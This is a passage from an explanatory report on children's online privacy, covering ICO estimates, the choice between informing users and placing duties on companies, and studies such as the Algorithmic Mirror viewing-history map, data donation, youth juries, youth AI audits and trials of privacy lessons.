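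Five million child users would be fewer than five million children, because some children use several platforms. *Children's code strategy* (2025), an earlier review by the ICO's own economists, explains that its estimate of users who could be affected counts some children more than once for this reason. The review put 747,000 children at 6 per cent of all UK children aged 3 to 17, which implies a total of about 12.5 million. Five million would therefore be at most 40 per cent of them, or 20 per cent if the average affected child used two of the platforms.

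The estimate also counts children who use a service that changed something even if the change made little or no difference to them, such as a teenager who had already turned off location sharing. The companies might have made some of the changes without the ICO. ICO staff were fairly confident that most changes were at least partly due to their work, but they interviewed only three platforms for the 2025 review. Those interviews confirmed that the ICO was at least partly responsible for changes at two platforms and had influenced a decision about a change at the third.

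Mason had used Reddit to watch violent videos that TikTok censored. After Reddit introduced age checks, he downloaded it again and said he saw "only news", but he also described watching a shooting there that took place two months after the checks began. The checks may have changed what he could see, but they did not reduce the data that Reddit collected about him.

### Informed users or duties on companies

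People who favour informed users want families to learn about privacy as they learn about other dangers. GB News' *Online privacy should be treated like 'stranger danger' warnings, says UK regulator* describes the ICO's advice to parents in these terms. The best argument for this approach is that a 16-year-old who understands inferred data can apply this to an app that launched yesterday, whereas regulators took years to penalise TikTok. Teenagers may also differ in how personalised they want their feeds to be.

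Age checks are another reason to be wary of putting the duty on companies. Reddit argued that the ICO's approach would require it to collect more private information from its users (Figueiredo, 2026, *Reddit to appeal UK fine of £14.5m*). This is a serious objection, because an adult who wants to discuss an illness anonymously has good reason not to show a website her passport.

One argument for placing duties on companies is that informed users can still do little to control their data. Even if Bryanna had understood everything about HexaAway, she would have had to switch off its options one by one and trust its partners to comply. Neither she nor Dina could have checked what happened to the data. 5Rights Foundation's *ICO research illustrates risk to children's data* argues that companies are placing the burden of protecting privacy on children and their parents. Relying on informed users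 would also favour well-educated young people, who are more likely to notice profiling.

Young people who try to protect themselves can also choose the wrong tool. In BMG Research's survey, 26 per cent had used a VPN, a service that hides a person's location by sending their internet traffic through another computer. Privacy was the most common reason users gave, and 81 per cent of users felt safer online because they used a VPN. But none of the children who discussed VPNs in the home interviews could clearly explain how VPNs affect personal data. A VPN does not hide what someone types into ChatGPT while logged in, and the VPN company can see which sites they visit.

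The ICO's guidance suggests a partial answer to Reddit's objection. A company can give every user the full protections of the Children's code instead of finding out who is a child. A false birth date would then not affect those protections, and nobody would need a face scan to get them. But adults would get settings designed for children, although they could change many of them, and companies would lose some advertising income. This approach does not solve the problem for services with a minimum age, such as Reddit, because the ICO expects them to keep younger children out.

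Placing duties on companies seems the better remedy for data sharing, inference and training, because users cannot see these happening and can rarely reverse them. Strong defaults would also help children who press "consent" just to close a pop-up. But young people will still have to make some decisions themselves. A 16-year-old deciding whether to tell a chatbot about her friend's eating disorder will decide better if she knows that the company keeps the conversation.

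## What changes when young people see their own data

People who argue for informing young people assume that knowing what companies hold about them will change how young people think or act. Much of the teaching uses invented characters or simulated feeds, and the children who watched videos about Lola's data on YouTube did not always connect her data with their own. Kondo and colleagues therefore built a tool, Algorithmic Mirror, and used it from July to September 2025 to show the 27 adolescents in their study a map of their own viewing.

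### From a viewing history to a map

Researchers first guided each participant through the platforms' own download tools in a session of up to an hour. Some files arrived within hours and others took weeks.

To identify what each video was about, the tool then followed TikTok's links to find captions, added automatic transcripts to YouTube's titles where it could, and looked up Netflix's titles in a film database.

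An early version of the tool grouped videos by platform instead of by subject because it was picking up differences in writing style. Netflix descriptions are summaries, TikTok captions are full of hashtags and emoji, and YouTube descriptions often contain links and promotions. Having a language model rewrite every description as a short summary fixed the problem.

Another model turned each summary into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that summaries with similar meanings got similar lists. Suppose, to keep it simple, that each list has only two numbers. A basketball highlights video might be (0.9, 0.1), a basketball training video (0.8, 0.3) and a lasagne recipe (0.1, 0.9). The distance between the two basketball videos is:

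√(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22

The distance between the highlights and the lasagne is:

√(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13

Real vectors have many hundreds of numbers, so the tool used a method called UMAP to flatten them into a two-dimensional map while keeping similar videos close together. Each video appeared as a dot, coloured by platform. The tool labelled the most common topics first and added rarer ones as the user zoomed in. A slider along the bottom replayed the map over time.

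The participants uploaded nearly 750,000 videos, an average of about 28,000 each. To process them, the tool sent titles and descriptions to OpenAI, which keeps such data for up to 30 days to check for abuse. The researchers removed identifying details first, and chose not to use browser histories or chatbot logs because those would have revealed much more.

### What surprised the participants

Each session lasted about an hour, and some participants joined with friends, classmates or siblings. Most already knew that platforms recommend videos based on what they have watched. They knew much less about data moving between companies. A handful thought this could happen, but only if the user had linked the accounts. A few mentioned cookies, but none connected them with their recommendations.

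The young people had hardly thought about how long companies keep data. When the researchers asked, a few guessed forever. Others guessed a couple of years, because they thought old data would soon be useless. One 14-year-old no longer watched the same things on TikTok as a year earlier, and couldn't see why the company would save the old records.

The timeline therefore shocked many participants. Some histories went back to 2015, when the participants were four or five, although the paper elsewhere gives five years as the longest period covered. One 14-year-old called the map "a copy of their childhood over the years". Many could not remember watching a large share of the videos. One worked out that a cluster labelled "writing assistance" came from YouTube saving adverts for Grammarly, a writing tool, in the history.

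Some could now explain how a company might infer things from the record. A 15-year-old pointed out that someone with their history probably lived in Asia or somewhere else where Japanese culture is popular. A 14-year-old thought that six months of TikTok viewing would show how they had been feeling and what had been happening in their life.

Participants may also have drawn some conclusions that the map couldn't support. One thought it was "cool" that rivals like YouTube, TikTok and Netflix shared viewing data. The map combined data from the three companies because participants had uploaded those files themselves, so it wasn't evidence that the companies exchange viewing histories. Companies do pass data to one another in other ways. Similarly, a 12-year-old who liked music but not the piano supposed that "they" had wrongly guessed an interest in the piano. The guess came from the researchers'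 tool, which used whatever descriptions it could find, and the platform may have guessed something else.

### Excited, and still without control

Most participants found the power of the inferences exciting, cool or very interesting, even though many disliked companies collecting and sharing the data. Some were also frightened. A few were simply content, including one who wanted every platform to pool its data because the recommendations would improve.

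This makes sense, since the map reminded participants of old phases, such as a Minecraft craze, and of programmes they had loved as small children. But a display that makes people fond of their data could also make them more comfortable with having it collected. A company that offered teenagers a map like this might gain their goodwill without giving them any more say over their data.

The participants had some tactics for influencing their feeds, such as searching for particular videos, watching more of one genre or ignoring what they didn't like, but they lacked a way to change the profile itself. One wanted a button to erase everything the algorithm had inferred. Others worried that they would lose features if they deleted their data. A 16-year-old said that the companies already had the old data, and that limiting new collection was hard for someone who wanted to keep watching YouTube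 and Netflix. A 15-year-old thought there were too many data points to pick out the unwanted ones.

The young people disagreed about whether it was better to know. One said that seeing the data wouldn't change anything for the companies but was "nicer for me". A 13-year-old thought it wasn't nice to know if you were uncomfortable with it, and compared data collection to a pair of digital eyes spying on you.

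Kondo and colleagues had no comparison group and did not follow up to see whether participants had changed any settings or habits. They also asked leading questions, such as whether participants were surprised. Sixteen of the 27 participants lived in Japan, four in the UK, four elsewhere in Europe and three in other countries. The team noticed no differences between countries, but with groups this small they could have detected only very large ones. Only nine participants uploaded data from more than one platform, so most never saw their viewing combined across companies. The study is good evidence that a map of their own data can surprise teenagers and get them thinking, but it doesn't show whether they act differently afterward.

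### Giving a copy to researchers

Young people can also donate the data they download, by giving researchers a copy of some of what a platform holds about them. In *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents*, Yap, Skeggs and colleagues (2025) tested this in spring 2024 with 358 British students aged 13 to 18, most of them 16 or over. The students answered three short surveys a day for two weeks and then downloaded their Instagram or TikTok data. They could look at graphs of it, delete anything they did not want to share, and donate the rest.

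Before the main study, the researchers ran focus groups with 11 adolescents and advisory panels with 16. Misunderstandings were common, and some participants thought that donating data meant handing over passwords and account details. They were wrong about this study, whose software ran on the student's own device and passed on only selected items. But the researchers acknowledge that a raw download can contain sensitive account information. A teenager usually can't tell from a website whether it will filter the file before uploading it, so it is sensible to be suspicious until someone explains.

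The adolescents were generally willing to donate their data if the research was legitimate and the data anonymous. Some also wanted to protect other people's data, whereas none of the children quoted in the British home interviews raised this concern about discussing friends with ChatGPT. The adolescents' willingness came partly from digital resignation. One said that Google was collecting the data anyway, so they "would rather donate to a trusted source". Resignation may therefore lead people to share more data, as well as to stop protecting it.

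Of the 358 students who took part, about 42 per cent donated their Instagram data and 35 per cent their TikTok data. The headline figures are higher, at 78.9 and 65.8 per cent, because they appear to count only the 190 students who completed the final questionnaire, which gives 150 and 125 donations. Some of those who dropped out will have objected to sharing, and others will have tired of the surveys or got stuck on the download, so it is hard to judge how many students were willing to donate.

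Focus group members also felt uncomfortable or guilty when they saw how many videos they had watched, and the advisory panels warned that teenagers had already heard enough messages that made them feel this way. Guilt focuses teenagers on their own habits, but students learning about profiling also need to think about what the company does.

### Juries and data cards

Discussing data in general takes fewer resources than having young people download their own. By 2020, researchers in the English Midlands had run 25 "youth juries", two-hour workshops in which about ten young people at a time debated how online services work and recommended changes. *A call to action* (Portillo, Dowthwaite and colleagues, 2024) describes the results from all 260 participants, most of them aged 13 to 17.

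In 11 of the juries, the researchers laid out 45 cards, each naming a type of data that a platform might collect, such as "clothes size", "relationship status" or "current location". *It's Your Private Information. It's Your Life*, by Dowthwaite, Creswick and colleagues, reports that participants could often name only two or three types before they saw the cards. Participants then combined cards to see what a company might infer. For instance, a phone that is in the same place from 8.30 to 3.15 every weekday reveals where its owner goes to school. Many participants found such inferences "creepy".

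A second set of cards had money printed on the back. The researchers asked how free services earn their income and then turned the cards over. Several participants wondered whether this explained the nuisance calls they received. Others were unconcerned. One said that companies should be able to sell data if they needed to, because there are "some things you can't control". Another doubted that anyone would be bothered about them in particular.

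The cards show what companies might collect, while the map shows what three companies recorded about one person. But the cards cover much more, including location and health, and a teacher could use them right away without anyone having to reveal their viewing history to a classmate.

The jurors also wanted to know why an algorithm had done something and which of their data it had used. The researchers showed them a flowchart, some computer code and an equation that Facebook had used to describe its news feed. Few thought that code would mean anything to most users. One suggested, "Don't release the code, release what the code does". Many wanted control too, and one praised an Amazon option that let shoppers correct a recommendation. In the 11 later juries, 72 per cent of participants thought the government should do more to keep the internet safe and neutral.

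These young people gave their opinions after discussing the subject for two hours, so the opinions don't show what teenagers in general think. They also don't show how long the effect lasts.

### Testing the system instead

Young people can also investigate an AI system without seeing any data about themselves by doing an *audit*, which means trying many inputs and looking for patterns in the outputs. Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, asked 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and Google's search suggestions by getting outputs they considered wrong or harmful.

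At first the participants mostly tried controversial topics, factual checks and odd scenes, such as a meatball sandwich on top of the Empire State Building. One girl who crocheted noticed that generated pictures showed impossible stitches. The researchers then gave a 15-minute lesson on bias and repeated the exercise. The share of inputs about identity, such as race, gender or occupation, rose from 11 to 48 per cent.

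The lesson had used examples of this kind, including image results for "secretary" that mostly showed white women. The teenagers may have understood something new about AI, or they may have followed the hint in those examples. All of them had the lesson, so the researchers could not compare them with teenagers who had a second try without it. Fifteen of the 17 already had some experience with computing.

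The approach could help young people understand profiling, since a class could compare what the same search or app shows different people. But auditors need someone to act on what they find. Most of the teenagers thought reports should go to the companies or people who make the AI. One expected that companies wouldn't deal with the reports because "they just want money".

### What privacy lessons change

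Unlike the studies above, controlled trials can show whether teaching makes a difference. One of the larger trials tested Be Internet Awesome, a free set of lessons from Google, in the 2018–19 school year. Researchers randomly assigned American primary schools to teach the lessons or wait, and analysed answers from 1,072 pupils, mostly aged about 9 to 12, in 14 schools. The pupils answered the same questions before the lessons and about two to three months after.

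| Outcome | Odds ratio | Approximate effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what "digital footprint" means | 2.09 | 0.41 |
| Can recognise signs of a safe website | 2.07 | 0.40 |
| Knows what "catfishing" means | 1.99 | 0.38 |
| Feels able to handle something upsetting online | 1.54 | 0.24 |
| Feels able to handle someone being mean online | 1.34 | 0.16 |
| Privacy habits, such as checking settings | No significant difference | – |

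An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in the two groups. If half of the untaught pupils knew what a digital footprint was, a ratio of 2.09 would mean that about 68 per cent of the taught pupils did. The last column converts the ratios to a common scale, on which researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

The lessons improved pupils' knowledge and confidence but had no detectable effect on what they said they did about privacy. However, many pupils didn't yet post anything online, so fewer of them could show a change in habits. The two groups also differed somewhat at the start, and two of the comparison schools taught other lessons on internet safety. The curriculum deals mostly with strangers, passwords and posts, so the trial provides little evidence about commercial profiling.

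A newer trial found a similar split. Yalcin and Kadiroğlu (2025), in *A Nurse-Led, School-Based Scenario, and Puzzle-Based Digital Privacy Education*, randomly assigned 184 pupils aged 9 to 11 at a Turkish school to 12 sessions of scenarios, puzzles and animations, or to a comparison group. Afterwards the taught pupils scored higher on privacy awareness, but the groups did not differ significantly in autonomy (p = 0.087). Autonomy did rise within the taught group, but children of this age may become more independent over a term anyway, so that rise alone doesn't show that the lessons increased autonomy.

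A p-value doesn't give the size of an effect, but the size of the groups allows a rough estimate. If the researchers used an ordinary test of two averages, p = 0.087 corresponds to a test score of about 1.72, and the difference in autonomy was about:

1.72 × √(1/93 + 1/91) ≈ 0.25 standard deviations

By the same calculation, a difference in awareness had to reach about 0.29 to count as significant. The effect on awareness may have been much larger than that, but the result for autonomy does not prove that the lessons failed. A trial needs about 250 pupils in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.25.

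Some lessons do change decisions, at least in an experiment. Andrews, Walker and Kees (2019), in *Children and Online Privacy Protection*, gave some children and teenagers a quiz with feedback, others an educational video, and the rest neither. Both the quiz and the video improved participants' beliefs about online safety and led them to restrict the sharing of YouTube videos more. Andrews and colleagues argue that knowledge protects a child only if she thinks of it when she is sharing something, and that she is more likely to do so after a quiz just beforehand than after a lesson two months earlier.

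The best evidence on everyday behaviour comes from a study of 4,460 pupils at seven high schools in New South Wales, Australia, described in *Research news*, an article in the education magazine Teacher. Researchers from Charles Sturt University used a small, cheap device to show pupils the signals their phones were sending out over Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, then taught them how to stop this, for example by turning off Bluetooth or taking their own name out of their phone's name. Pupils' knowledge improved, while their attitudes to privacy settings changed least. At two of the schools, devices that recorded the signals also picked up substantially less traffic afterwards.

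This study is rare in measuring what phones did instead of asking pupils what they did. But it had no comparison schools, so the traffic might have fallen for another reason, such as pupils keeping their phones switched off during the study.

In *Teaching privacy*, Finkelhor, Jones and Mitchell (2021) doubt that privacy lessons are a good way to protect children online from dangers such as grooming and bullying. They argue that privacy is too abstract, and norms about it are changing too fast, for lessons to give clear messages. The objection is weaker for lessons about data collection, because some of the facts are definite and don't depend on norms. For example, uninstalling an app does not delete the company's records.

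### Does awareness without control help?

A teenager who learns how much a company knows about them, but can do nothing about it, may feel more determined or more helpless. None of these studies randomly gave some young people only information and others both information and a working way to control their data, so they cannot show which reaction is more likely.

The Australian pupils learnt about a problem and a fix that took a few taps, and their phones apparently shared less data afterwards. Kondo's participants saw years of records that they could not easily edit, and their reactions ranged from delight to unease. The jurors often felt powerless, yet many wanted new rules and more choice. Portillo and colleagues found resignation and demands for change in the same workshops, so a young person who has given up on her own settings may still support regulation, which a study would miss if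 it asked only whether she had changed a setting.

A control must also be easy to find. For *Available but Not Usable* (2026), researchers watched teenagers look for privacy and safety settings on social media, and compared the clicks, screens and scrolling that each route required with what the teenagers did. Searching for the settings took the most effort. The researchers had not planned the sessions as lessons, but the teenagers often learned from them. Trying to use a real setting may therefore teach young people about privacy as well as test the design.

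The researchers suggest that platforms could show a control where it is relevant to what a teenager is doing. For example, an app might explain beside a basketball video that it appeared because she had watched ten others, and offer to reset that interest. This would give her the reason the jurors asked for and the reset one of Kondo's participants wanted. Campbell and Shrestha also call for privacy education that builds practical skills.

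A fairly simple trial could test whether control makes the difference. Researchers could show one group of teenagers a map of their data, give a second group the same map with a working reset button, and show a third group neither. After three months, they could check the teenagers' settings and ask them whether protecting their data felt worth the effort. With 250 in each group, the trial would need about 750 teenagers, roughly twice as many as took part in the data donation study.
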